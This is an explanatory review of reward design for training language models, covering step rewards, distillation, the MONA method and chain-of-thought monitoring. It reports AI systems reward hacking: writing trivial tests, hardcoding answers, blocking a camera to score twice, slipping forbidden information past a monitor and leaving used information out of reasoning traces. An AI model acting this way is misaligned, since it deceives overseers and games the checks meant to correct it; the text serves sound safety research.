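When a problem comes with a worked solution, a program can compare a model's steps with it. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) did this on GSM8K with a 0.5-billion-parameter model. A step counted as correct if its result matched one of the calculations in the reference solution, and the process reward was the share of correct steps. Solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference received a penalty.

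They trained the model with GRPO, using this reward, a final-answer check, and mixtures of the two. They measured accuracy on all 1,319 test problems but examined the reasoning on only 45 of them. A trace counted as valid if it had no contradictions, invalid steps or unsupported jumps.

| Reward | Accuracy | Valid traces | Average deviation from reference length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 33.13% | 56% | 3.00 steps |
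| Final answer only | 53.75% | 40% | 3.64 steps |
| Steps 90%, final answer 10% | 61.10% | 60% | 3.49 steps |
| Steps only | 63.73% | 22% | 6.49 steps |

Rewarding steps alone gave the highest accuracy, almost ten points above rewarding final answers, but also the least valid reasoning. The paper's abstract says step-only training produced more valid steps and more suitable lengths than outcome-only training, but the results show fewer valid traces and less suitable lengths. Step-only training produced valid traces on ten of the 45 problems (22%) and outcome-only training on eighteen (40%), so the gap between them could partly be chance. The gap between step-only training and the mixture, which reached 60%, is harder to explain by chance.

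The reward itself is a likely cause of the long, inconsistent traces. Suppose the reference has four steps and the model gets three of its own four right, for a reward of 0.75. If the model repeats two of the correct calculations and each repetition counts as a match, five of its six steps are correct and the reward rises to 0.83. The penalty doesn't apply because the solution is exactly 1.5 times as long as the reference. Palandye and colleagues found that models trained only on step rewards sometimes repeated steps.

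The accuracy gain more likely came from partial credit. On a problem that a model solves one time in ten, all five of its sampled answers will be wrong 59% of the time, and a final-answer check then provides no training signal. Step matching can still give higher rewards to the answers that came closest. Better credit assignment within each solution probably did not cause the gain, because the program combined the step grades into one number and GRPO gave every token in the answer the same advantage.

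However, partial credit did not always help. In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) trained three models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters on two kinds of deduction problem. In one, the model had to work out the price of a restaurant dish from a chain of comparisons, or answer "Unknown" if a necessary comparison was missing. GRPO with outcome rewards taught all three models to write "Unknown" every time, which scored exactly 50% because half the problems had no answer.

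None of the step-reward designs the researchers tried provided a useful signal on either kind of problem, for any of the three models. The setting seems ideal for step rewards, because the models almost never completed a chain correctly. The researchers divided the reasoning at sentences, line breaks or explicit markers. They graded steps with a language model, with rules that matched intermediate values, and with measures of the model's uncertainty. They also varied how they combined step rewards with outcome rewards.

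The researchers describe these attempts briefly in an appendix, without scores, so it is hard to tell how close any of them came to working. Still, the failure of value matching shows that the GSM8K result does not extend to every task with known steps. One plausible explanation is that the GSM8K model could already solve a third of its problems, while the deduction models solved at most 0.7% of the answerable ones.

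Two other changes did help the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Training it on easier problems first, still with outcome rewards, raised its accuracy on the price problems to 97.1%. Adding a correct reference solution to every group of sampled answers raised it to 99.3%. If all five of the model's own answers are wrong, GRPO gives the reference solution an advantage of +2.24 and each wrong answer −0.45, so the model still gets a training signal. The reference was therefore more useful as an example to imitate than for scoring steps. Neither change was reliable on the smallest model, which stayed at 50.0% with easier problems and reached 60.6% with reference solutions.

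### A teacher's judgement of every token

On-policy distillation, which DeepSeek used to combine its specialist models, provides a signal at every token without a reference solution. For each token $y_t$ that the student writes, the signal compares the teacher's probability with the student's own:

$$r_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

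If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5, the signal is −2.30 when the teacher gives it 0.05 and +0.59 when the teacher gives it 0.9. The formula resembles PRIME's, but PRIME's reward model has to learn from the student's results which tokens should score higher, while a teacher's probabilities already favor some tokens over others.

A long trace can therefore provide thousands of signals from a single attempt, where GRPO provides one. This makes distillation attractive whenever a better model exists, but a fair comparison with GRPO has to include the computation used to train that model. In DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter experiment, for example, imitation beat reinforcement learning, but the imitating model benefited from the computation DeepSeek had already used to train its teacher.

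The developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to use as a teacher. DeepSeek used its own specialist models instead. In self-distillation, the teacher can be the same model with extra help, such as a correct solution in its prompt. Both approaches still need an initial source of improvement, which for DeepSeek's reasoning specialists was verifiers.

### Turns in agent tasks and actions in robotics

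Agents have the most to gain from better credit assignment, because hundreds of actions may come before a single reward. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) adapts PRIME's idea to an agent's separate actions. The reward model learns from pairs of attempts at the same task. It predicts the probability that attempt 1 is better than attempt 2 from the difference between their total rewards:

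$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{t} r_\phi(a_t^1) - \sum_{t} r_\phi(a_t^2)\Big)$$

Here $r_\phi(a_t)$ is the reward for the action at turn $t$, given everything the agent has observed so far. If the rewards for one attempt's actions total 0.8 and those for the other's total 0.1, the model gives the first attempt a 67% chance of being better. The method requires only a judgement of which attempt went better, so it can also handle tasks where success is a matter of degree.

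Robotics has the same problem of late rewards. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, collected successful and failed attempts and trained a network to tell their actions apart. The robot then received the outcome reward plus a bonus for actions that were more common in successes:

$$r(s,a) = r^{\text{out}}(s) + \lambda\, \mathrm{clip}\left(\log \frac{w^{+}(s,a)}{w^{-}(s,a)}\right)$$

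The frequencies $w^+$ and $w^-$ are how often successful and failed attempts, respectively, took action $a$ in situation $s$. An action that appears in 40% of successes and 10% of failures has a log ratio of +1.39. Clipping limits the size of the bonus or penalty. Fine-tuning $\pi_0$, a general-purpose robot model, was about twice as fast with this reward as with the outcome reward alone. On some physical robot tasks, the method worked where outcome-only training learned nothing.

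Tsao and colleagues also proved that any policy that maximizes the new reward maximizes the outcome reward. The proof requires that an action in a given situation always has the same effect, so that a robot that once succeeded from some point can do so again. Writing a mathematics solution satisfies this condition, since adding a given step to a text always produces the same longer text. Business tasks do not satisfy it, so if a reckless sales email happens to win a contract, the bonus may encourage the agent to send more of them, even though the next customer may react differently. The method still worked on the researchers' physical robots, which did not strictly satisfy the condition.

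### Which signals are process-based objectives

The table compares the main signals with a process-based objective, which rewards a step based only on how an overseer judges it in advance.

| Step signal | What decides a step's score | Does the step get credit for later rewards? |
|---|---|---|
| VinePPO | Change in the policy's chance of a correct answer | Yes, through that chance |
| Progress under a prover | Change in the prover's chance of a correct answer | Not for later progress, but yes for the final answer |
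| PRIME | Patterns learned from correct and incorrect answers | Yes |
| Solution matching | Agreement with a solution written in advance | Yes, since all steps share one total |
| On-policy distillation | A teacher's probability for each token | Not necessarily |
| Success matching in robotics | Frequency in successful and failed attempts | Yes |

Four of the six signals come directly from outcomes. *Rewarding Progress* argues that process rewards should "indirectly maximize" final correctness rather than mainly measure whether each step is mathematically correct, because a model may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way to an answer. Its progress reward is myopic in that each step gets credit only for its own progress, but the policy still gains by doing whatever makes a correct answer more likely.

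Solution matching comes closest to a process-based objective because nothing that happens after a step changes whether it matches the reference solution. But each step also gets a share of the credit for later steps, and the last calculation in a GSM8K solution is usually the final answer, so earlier steps are still partly rewarded for the outcome. Solution matching also requires an existing solution to the problem, which an overseer approving a business plan in advance doesn't have.

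Whether distillation serves an outcome-based or process-based objective depends on how the teacher was trained. A student that learns from a teacher trained with verifiers acquires preferences shaped by outcome rewards, even if nobody checks the student's own answers. If the teacher had instead learned to predict an overseer's approval, the same algorithm could serve a process-based one.

These successes weaken the premise that outcome rewards beat process rewards, but they provide little evidence that process-based objectives can compete with outcome-based ones. Most of the gains came from assigning credit for outcomes more precisely, which could also make outcome training more effective at reinforcing harmful means. If the business adviser whose accounting trick inflated reported profit received a single reward at the end of the year, the credit would be spread over every decision it had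 made. A progress reward based on expected reported profit would give the trick the most credit and reinforce it directly.

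## Two safety strategies: ignoring results and leaving reasoning ungraded

Most of the step signals that improved on outcome-only training still rewarded steps for leading to good results. MONA, published by Google DeepMind researchers in 2025, is much closer to what Christiano and Karnofsky had in mind, because an action's reward doesn't depend on what happens in later steps. Its experiments are the most direct test so far of whether training on an overseer's foresight can produce useful behavior. Other researchers favor a nearly opposite precaution for reasoning models, which is to reward the result and leave the written reasoning ungraded so that it stays informative to anyone who monitors it.

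### How MONA changes the update

An agent trained with MONA works in steps, each of which might be a message, an edit to a program or an hour of research. At step $i$ the agent is in situation $s_i$ and takes action $a_i$. It receives an instantaneous reward $r_i^I$ for what the action achieves immediately. This reward is often zero until the end of the task. The agent also receives an approval reward $r_i^A$, which is the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task.

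Ordinary reinforcement learning can use exactly the same rewards. With $r_i = r_i^I + r_i^A$, and without baselines, it moves the model's parameters in the direction

$$\Big(\sum_{j=i}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\, r_j\Big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

MONA moves them in the direction

$$r_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

The only change is that the sum over later steps is gone. In their experiments with language models, Farquhar and colleagues let the agent finish the task, then split the record into single steps and ran a standard algorithm as if each step were a complete episode. The agent can still learn to carry out a long plan, but it learns the plan from the overseer's forecasts rather than from finding out which plans ended well.

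Farquhar and colleagues also proved which incentives MONA removes. They define an agent as having an incentive to control something if its action can raise its reward by influencing that thing. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the agent an incentive to control every later situation and reward, while MONA limits this to the immediate situation and the two rewards for the current action. The agent can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about what it is doing now, but not by weakening the overseer today to make next week's approval easier to get.

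The theorem describes only what training rewards, so a trained model could still cheat over several steps. For example, the first step of a scheme might win approval for an unrelated reason, and a later step could exploit it. The researchers considered this much less dangerous than training that searches for such schemes.

### Tests that are too easy

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a short programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another copy of the model graded the tests, checking whether each input was valid and each expected output correct. The grader wasn't told to consider how much of the problem the tests covered. The program's reward was the share of the model's own tests that the program passed, minus 0.002 per character of code. This setup stands in for work such as research or complex software development, where developers may have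 to rely on an AI to help define success.

A model can write a test that is correct but useless. If the problem is to count certain items in a list, the model can write a single test, for the empty list, where the right answer is 0. It can then submit a program that always returns 0, which passes the test.

Suppose the grader gives a thorough set of tests 0.9 and a trivial set 0.8. A 300-character program passes eight of the ten thorough tests, and a 40-character program passes all ten trivial ones. The experiment gave the grade for the tests a tenth of the weight of the program's reward, so the totals are:

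| Tests | Weighted grade for the tests | Reward for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.09 | 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Trivial | 0.08 | 1.00 − 0.08 = 0.92 | 1.00 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours trivial tests because it compares the totals, whereas MONA favours thorough tests because it compares only 0.09 with 0.08 when it updates the test-writing step.

Farquhar and colleagues trained ten models with each method, and the results followed this pattern. Models given ordinary training earned higher measured rewards than those trained with MONA, but their programs did worse on tests that the models had not written. The paper plots these results as curves without giving final scores, so the size of the difference is hard to state.

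The experiment shows little about how MONA would affect an already capable programmer. Gemini had trained so heavily on similar problems that it had no room to improve, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer and write incorrect solutions. Both methods therefore started from an artificially low level.

MONA's success also depended on the grader scoring thorough tests at least slightly higher. Filan (2025), in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, pointed out that a grader that checked only correctness would give trivial tests full marks. Lindner, one of the paper's authors, replied that training would then not push the model towards trivial tests either, so the result would depend on the model's initial habits. He suspected that the language model used as the grader gave more comprehensive tests higher scores without being told to, much as a person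 might find ten nearly identical tests odd. The researchers did not test rewarding correctness alone. However, a model given ordinary training with the same grader learned to cheat, so a slightly higher score for good tests was enough only when later rewards could not outweigh it.

MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step. Some models wrote programs that recognised each test input and returned a stored answer. The researchers relied on the length penalty to discourage this.

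In another environment, a model that reviewed loan applications learned to get forbidden information past a monitor when trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, but not when trained with MONA.

### Blocking the camera

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid, usually four squares by four, with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The agent is supposed to push one box into the hole. The episode ends when a camera pointed at the hole detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can put both boxes in the hole and score twice.

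The agent earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 points for each move. If the intended solution takes eight moves, it scores 0.92. Blocking the camera and sinking both boxes in twenty moves would score 1.80. The designers' standard, which is hidden from the agent, gives +1 for the first box and −1 for the second.

Farquhar and colleagues could simulate an ideal overseer here because they could calculate the best policy under that hidden standard. The approval for a move was the expected future score of an agent following that policy. They then added random noise to imitate overseers with poorer foresight. They also varied how many future steps training took into account, from one (MONA) to all 50 in an episode.

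With a horizon of one step, the agent did not learn to block the camera. Blocking became more common as the horizon grew. Noisy approval made the agent worse at the task, so it needed a longer horizon to perform well. Even with a lot of noise, the researchers could find a horizon at which the agent usually did the task without cheating. Without any approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to learn the task at all, but it cheated less than an agent with very noisy approval.

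The safe horizon also depended on how hard it was to cheat. In a version where the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera, the horizon could be longer before cheating appeared. Developers usually don't know how many steps a hack takes, so they would have to choose the horizon by conservative guesswork.

The researchers repeated the comparison with a neural network trained by PPO. MONA learned to push in one box, while ordinary PPO learned to block the camera in two of three runs. The researchers also started MONA from a network that always cheated, and it learned to stop. A method could also appear safe because its agent never tried the harmful strategy, but this agent tried it constantly at first.

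### From an ideal overseer to a learned one

The ideal overseer in Camera Dropbox knew the best way to do the task as intended. Real overseers lack this knowledge, so much of the case for MONA depends on how well it works with imperfect foresight. Heath (2026) made an early attempt to test this in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, training one classifier to predict the probability that a move would lead to the intended behavior and another to predict the probability of reward hacking. The approval reward was the first probability minus the second.

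| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with an ideal overseer | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% |

The learned overseer avoided hacking but lost almost all of the useful behavior. This loss is not a reliable measure of the alignment tax, because the training runs differed greatly in length. The first two rows come from data that DeepMind released with the original paper, whose runs lasted about a million steps. Heath's best run lasted 1,536 steps, about 650 times fewer, and he ran most configurations only once. Longer training might have produced an agent that did the task well, or one that hacked successfully.

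The zero in the last row is equally hard to interpret. Blocking the camera and sinking two boxes takes some skill, and an agent that usually fails to sink one box is unlikely to manage it. Heath acknowledges that his classifiers may have been too weak to train any coherent behavior, good or bad. They were also an odd substitute for an overseer, because they were trained on attempts labelled by outcome, including whether the agent had cheated, while MONA is meant for cases where nobody can recognise the cheating.

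How an overseer arrives at a forecast affects both safety and performance. Farquhar and colleagues arrange the options roughly from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer judges an action | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts how much it would help if the overseer finished the task | Rejects good plans that the overseer could not carry out |
| Predicts how much it would help if the agent continued | Rejects good plans that the overseer cannot understand |
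| Asks a prediction market or a research team | They may foresee a high score without mentioning that it comes from cheating |
| Finishes the task in a simulator | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack unawares |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator | Rewards any hack that works in the simulator |
| Has the agent finish the task in the real world | Gives the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning |

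They expected the second option to be right in many cases. It lets an agent do things its overseer could not do, as long as the overseer can see why those things would help.

Better foresight can also make oversight less safe. In the interview, Filan raised the AI researcher Richard Ngo's 2020 objection that an overseer who imagines the future can be fooled by what he imagines. Suppose an agent proposes to set up a subsidiary with instructions to maximise profit. An overseer who cannot predict what the subsidiary will do has little reason to approve, and one who foresees that it will make its money by fraud will refuse. But an overseer who correctly predicts the profit and misses the fraud might approve. Lindner thought a person thinking the plan through was unlikely to make that mistake, but agreed that a prediction market easily could.

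### How capable a foresight-trained agent could be

MONA can in principle outperform its overseer. Suppose the approval for an action is the expected future reward if an expert $\mu$ takes over afterwards. The instantaneous reward and the approval then add up to the expert's Q-function:

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a) = Q^\mu(s,a)$$

An agent that picks the action with the highest value in every situation does at least as well as the expert:

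$$V^{\text{MONA}}(s) \ge V^\mu(s)$$

At each step, the agent makes the best single choice on the assumption that the expert will do the rest. This can outperform the expert, whereas perfect imitation would only match it. If the expert is already the best possible, MONA is too. Farquhar and colleagues proved both results, but only for accurate forecasts and perfect training, with success measured by the task's own reward. If that reward can be hacked, the expert who earns the most of it is one who hacks it, so the forecasts have to come from someone pursuing the intended goal, as they did in Camera Dropbox.

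AlphaGo's move 37, which Byrnes used to illustrate the tax, shows the limit of this kind of improvement. Farquhar and colleagues agreed that such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA. Filan, who follows computer Go, was less sure. Human experts wouldn't have chosen move 37, but they didn't dismiss it when they saw it, and Lee Sedol thought about it for a long time. Other AI innovations in the opening looked bad until people played them out, often for about ten moves in a game of around 200. Overseers who could look that far ahead might have approved them.

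He proposed testing this by training a Go program with MONA, using a strong amateur's judgement as the approval signal, and seeing how far the program could surpass the amateur. Lindner liked the idea and expected foresight-trained agents to reach well beyond human level in some fields, because judging is easier than inventing.

None of the MONA experiments tested whether the method does less useful work on ordinary tasks. The team had hoped to include more realistic demonstrations, but when the project began, language-model agents were too weak for reinforcement learning over many steps to succeed with any method. Farquhar and colleagues write that MONA will almost by definition get less of the measured reward than ordinary training. Whether it does less useful work depends on how much of that extra reward comes from hacking and how much from real skill. MONA did better by the true standard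 in the team's environments, which they designed to contain a tempting hack. On a task with an accurate reward, getting less reward would mean doing worse work. They advised against using MONA for current systems, whose mistakes they considered easy enough to find and fix.

MONA also needs a source of approval, and Lindner told Filan that collecting approval probably takes more resources than MONA saves by simplifying the update. But some experiments suggested that approval helped agents find good first steps sooner, so they spent more of their training on promising attempts.

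### A computer-using agent

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, asked in an online discussion of MONA how it would work for a general agent that operates a computer. He sketched a training run of a trillion basic actions, such as clicks, totalling ten trillion tokens. For every action, one model would argue in favour, another would argue against, and a third would decide, using 10,000 tokens between them. The judging would take ten quadrillion tokens, a thousand times as many as the agent wrote. He also worried that the agent would learn to take actions that the judges rated highly but that did not get the work done.

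Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, thought the design was more elaborate than such an agent needed. For a fairly weak agent, an ordinary human overseer or a single language model would be enough. He also suggested larger steps of perhaps 100 basic actions each. With the same 10,000 tokens per judgement, this would reduce judging to 100 trillion tokens, ten times the agent's own output.

Shah addressed the worry about useless actions with the example of an agent booking a table at a restaurant. An inattentive overseer might approve a click on "Menu" when the agent should have clicked on "Book". At the next step, the overseer can see the mistake and approve going back, and is unlikely to repeat the error immediately. Shah expected the agent to click on the wrong link sometimes but still get the table. He would also let the overseer see the immediate effect of each action, which would prevent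 many simple errors. This relaxes the rule that approval depends only on foresight, but still keeps later results out of the reward.

Kokotajlo then asked why companies weren't already doing this if it worked. Shah, who works for one, declined to speculate about their reasons. He did not think any AI company was so efficient that an idea it didn't use must be bad, and he repeated that there was little reason to use MONA while serious reward hacking was rare.

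The tax looks modest in the restaurant example because anyone can tell which link leads to a booking. The example doesn't cover harder cases, such as Byrnes's question to the bolt supplier. Another participant argued that MONA would still do well against the alternative on hard tasks, because it must be easier to deceive a person about the result of several weeks' work than about one step of it. This is plausible for deception, but an overseer who is hard to deceive may still be unable to tell which step is best.

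### Whether the tax is worth paying

In a separate discussion in early 2025 about which safety research to fund, another safety researcher agreed that MONA would work as intended but doubted that the research was a priority. He argued that if training on long-term results causes problems that companies can see, they will shorten the horizon without needing experiments in toy environments. If the problems are invisible, companies will have little reason to accept a less capable model. He guessed that the AI systems most important for speeding up safety research would not have serious invisible problems of this kind, and he preferred to sacrifice performance for other precautions, such as using weaker models where possible. He would change his mind if MONA reduced performance very little or if someone found good evidence of invisible, catastrophic reward hacking that MONA prevented.

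Shah replied that developers can see a problem without seeing its cause. Suppose ordinary training teaches a coding agent to leave out error checks because the resulting programs run faster. When the programs later fail in use, the developers blame the difficulty of anticipating everything and fix each failure separately. They would discover that the training method was responsible only if they compared the agent with one trained by MONA, whose code fails less often.

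He also thought companies could not simply adopt the method when they needed it. The algorithm is easy to run, but a first attempt at providing approval would probably work badly, so the comparison would make MONA look worse than it is. He thought the biggest open question by far was how to provide approval so that the model performs well, and he knew of nobody who had tried to answer it. The other researcher found Shah's account at least plausible, and the two agreed that companies should not use MONA yet. Neither had measured the tax. Heath's experiment the following year made a small start on the question, but its training runs were too short to measure the tax.

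### Leaving reasoning ungraded

The other strategy uses the reasoning trace as evidence. Let $z$ be the trace and $y$ the final answer. With an outcome reward, the trace does not enter the reward at all:

$$R(x, z, y) = R(x, y)$$

When only the final answer is rewarded, two traces that end in the same answer earn the same reward, whether or not a reader would approve of them. A model that considers cheating gains nothing directly by leaving this out of its trace, so a person or another model reading the trace may notice. Rewarding the reasoning adds a term such as $\lambda\, g(z)$, so the model is also trained to write traces that please whoever sets $g$. Lindner warned in his interview with Filan that step rewards for good-looking reasoning might hide unwanted behavior instead of removing it.

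This is why Korbak and colleagues, in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, asked developers to consider how their training decisions affect a monitor's ability to read a model's reasoning. They recommended using monitoring alongside other safety methods because it will miss some misbehavior. OpenAI had taken a similar position when it released o1 and declined to train the model's reasoning to follow company policies or users' preferences.

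Developers have commercial reasons to grade reasoning anyway. Users and journalists may read alarming thoughts in a trace, and penalizing such thoughts would probably reduce measured misbehavior. In the July 2025 discussion of Korbak and colleagues' paper, one participant suggested that a company could show users a tidy summary written by a smaller model and leave the original trace ungraded. Developers would then have no need to grade reasoning for the sake of appearances, but they would still be tempted to grade it to improve their measurements.

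Leaving a trace ungraded does not guarantee that it will be informative. The final reward still reinforces any writing that helps the model reach the right answer, including writing that people cannot follow, such as R1-Zero's mixed languages. DeepSeek added a language reward for R1 that grades the trace, though only for readability. A strict rule against grading reasoning would forbid this reward, and traces might then be harder to monitor.

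Earlier training can also affect what a model writes in its reasoning. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues mistakenly rewarded the model for mentioning a sensitive topic, but it still left the topic out while using the information. They thought the model had probably tended to avoid mentioning the topic before the experiment began. Developers who want informative traces therefore have to consider all of a model's training, not only the stage that teaches it to reason.

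### Grading actions but not private reasoning

MONA keeps later results out of the reward, and monitoring works best if private reasoning is also kept out of the reward. Whether a developer can do both depends on what counts as a step. If every line of reasoning is a step, the overseer has to grade the model's thoughts. If a step ends only when the agent acts, such as by sending an email or changing a file, the overseer can grade the action without grading the reasoning behind it. The auditors in Karnofsky's version also did this already, judging the AI's proposals and not its brainstorming.

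| Training method | Private reasoning | Actions | Later results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward at the end of the task | Ungraded | Ungraded | Rewarded |
| Approval for every reasoning step | Graded | Graded | Ignored |
| Approval for actions only | Ungraded | Graded | Ignored |

Approval for an action still affects the reasoning that led to it. If the overseer likes an email, the update makes every token in that step more likely, including the private reasoning, just as rewarding a correct answer does in mathematics. For the reasoning, the overseer's approval is therefore an outcome reward given at the end of the step.

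MONA can be compatible with final-answer checks. When a model answers a single mathematics question, the whole solution can count as one step and the check as its instantaneous reward. There are no later steps to ignore, so MONA and ordinary outcome training give the same update. R1-Zero's success is therefore not evidence against MONA. Lindner likewise described ordinary chatbot training on human preferences to Filan as already a kind of MONA, because it usually optimizes one response at a time. MONA and ordinary outcome training differ when an agent takes many actions and training can reward an early action for what happens much later.

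The two strategies together could compensate for some of each other's weaknesses. Under MONA, an agent can still oversell its current proposal, but a developer might notice this in an ungraded trace. The developer could then give the overseer better information or stricter instructions without penalising the trace. Repeated corrections would still put some indirect pressure on the reasoning, because agents whose traces revealed nothing would avoid them.

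Keeping the overseer away from the trace can also withhold useful evidence. In Byrnes's example of the $225 safety standard, the AI's private reasoning might show whether it is really unsure about the rule, but if the auditor's grade depends on that reasoning, training will favour reasoning that sounds unsure. Farquhar and colleagues suggest letting the agent explain its action before the overseer decides, which gives the overseer something to check. The explanation can be separate from the private reasoning. However, they warn that explanations also give the agent another way to win undeserved approval. Because the same parameters produce both texts, training a model to write persuasive explanations could also change its private reasoning.

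The Qwen Team used a monitor to penalise software-repair agents for taking shortcuts, and its experiment shows that grading conduct can work in practice. The agents still received their main reward for passing tests at the end, so the experiment did not combine this kind of grading with MONA.

A developer who combined them would have to decide how long a step should be. Longer steps leave more of the reasoning ungraded and let the agent discover better strategies, but they also give it more room to cheat before anyone checks its work. Lindner's advice to Filan was to choose the longest step in which the model could not cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people could not reverse. For example, an agent that now works for a day before anyone grades the result might instead work for an hour before the overseer judges whether its approach is good.

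## Right answers from wrong reasoning, and the grading of proofs

When developers reward only the final answer, training affects the quality of the reasoning only indirectly. This hardly matters to someone who only needs a number, but a student needs the explanation, and a proof consists entirely of reasoning. In the grade-school math experiments of 2022, models trained only on answers often reached correct answers through faulty steps. Later studies reached different conclusions about whether such training improves reasoning, largely because they measured different things.

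### Sound reasoning and right answers

GRPO gives a flawed solution the same advantage as a sound one if both end in the right answer. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that training on answers still favours sound reasoning on average. They assume that a sound trace leads to the right answer with probability $\alpha$ and an unsound one with a lower probability $\beta$. If a share $p$ of the traces is sound and the group of answers is large, the average advantages are

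$$\bar A_{\text{sound}} = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \bar A_{\text{unsound}} = \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The sound traces have a positive average, so training makes them more common.

Suppose 30% of a model's traces are sound, and that sound traces reach the right answer 80% of the time and unsound ones 20%. The average advantage is about +0.87 for sound traces and −0.37 for unsound ones. But 37% of the right answers come from unsound traces, and each of those gets +1.28, the same as any other right answer. Training therefore discourages unsound reasoning in general but reinforces the particular mistakes that lead to right answers. If a shortcut succeeds more often than the model's sound reasoning, the assumption fails and training makes the shortcut more common. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

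Their experiment addresses a dispute about Pass@K, the probability that at least one of $K$ sampled answers is right. Earlier work had found that base models catch up with answer-trained models on this measure when $K$ is large, which suggested that training only makes existing solutions more likely. Wen and colleagues replaced it with CoT-Pass@K, which requires at least one answer that is right and also has sound, complete reasoning. If $D$ of $G$ sampled answers meet both conditions, the estimate is

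$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \binom{G-D}{K}\Big/\binom{G}{K}$$

Suppose a model writes 16 answers, four of them are right, and only one of those four has sound reasoning. A random draw of four answers includes at least one right answer 73% of the time, but includes the one with sound reasoning only 25% of the time.

One study compared Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, with a version trained on final answers. A model with 8 billion parameters judged each trace three times, and the researchers checked some of the hardest cases by hand. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the base model caught up on Pass@K, but the trained model kept a clear lead on CoT-Pass@K, which also requires correct reasoning, for every $K$ up to 1,024. One AIME problem concerns a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola. The base model wrongly assumed the rhombus had to be a square and still arrived at the right answer, 480.

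The two models differed little on easier mathematics tests, and training did not improve results on a set that includes many physics questions. The grader also counted missing steps as errors, so part of the trained model's lead may come from writing out its work more fully.

Wen and colleagues then repeated the training themselves and found that reasoning improved from the first steps. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of its reasoning was still flawed. GRPO can do little to correct these flaws, because a question provides no training signal once every answer in its group is right.

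### Reasoning that the model does not use

A trace can be sound and still have little to do with how the model reached its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) introduces two measures that do not depend on judging individual steps.

Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) measures how much the trace changes the model's answer. The researchers cut the trace off after each token $k$ and record $p_k$, the probability that the model would then give the answer it eventually gave. They compare this with $p_T$, the probability after the whole trace:

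$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the model assigns its answer a 90% probability before it starts writing and that probability doesn't change, CIR is zero. If the probability stays at 10% until the last few words and then jumps to 90%, CIR is about 0.53 bits.

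Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) measures whether the trace contains enough information for another model to reach an answer. The researchers delete the answer from the trace and give the rest to the other model, once with the original question and once without it. SR is 1 if that model gives the same answer both times, and 0 otherwise.

Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on final answers for 40 tasks, such as rotating a grid of numbers or sorting words. CIR fell on 19 of the tasks and SR fell on 17. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

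On many of these tasks, the model probably did not need to write anything down. The researchers trained it again to answer without a trace. This version did about five points better on average on tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, but 18 points worse on tasks where either measure had ended high. In an extreme case, a different 3-billion-parameter model learned to fill its trace with the words "reasoning process here", which it had copied from the instructions.

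Training first on a few good examples helped. On eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero, the researchers had a model imitate 64 traces from a stronger model, without showing it the final answers, before training it on answers. SR then reached about 0.65, compared with less than 0.1 for a model that had not seen the examples, and accuracy also ended higher. DeepSeek similarly used examples in R1's cold start to make the reasoning readable.

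Adding CIR or SR to the reward also raised both measures without reducing accuracy. However, this means grading the trace, so a model may learn to write for its grader. A model rewarded for SR might, for example, repeat the question in its trace. Yu and colleagues removed such repetition and measured SR again, and it had still improved.

### How both findings can hold

The two studies used models of very different sizes and mostly different tasks. A small model can learn to rotate a grid without written reasoning, but a hard competition problem usually requires it. When Yu and colleagues trained on the hardest problems in MATH, their results moved in the same direction as Wen and colleagues'. Accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42.

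The measures also capture different properties:

| Measure | What raises it | Can false reasoning score well? |
|---|---|---|
| CoT-Pass@K | Right answers with reasoning that a grader accepts | Only if the grader misses the error |
| CIR | Answers that the model settles on while writing | Yes |
| SR | Traces that lead another model to one answer | Yes |

One of the published MATH samples asks for the area of the region where $y \ge |x|$ and $y \le 3 - |x|$. After training, the model described the region as a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, which gives an area of 4.5. The region is actually a square with diagonals of length 3, which also has an area of 4.5. The new trace is more detailed than the one from before training, and a reader could follow it to the right number. An answer check would reward it in full despite the wrong geometry.

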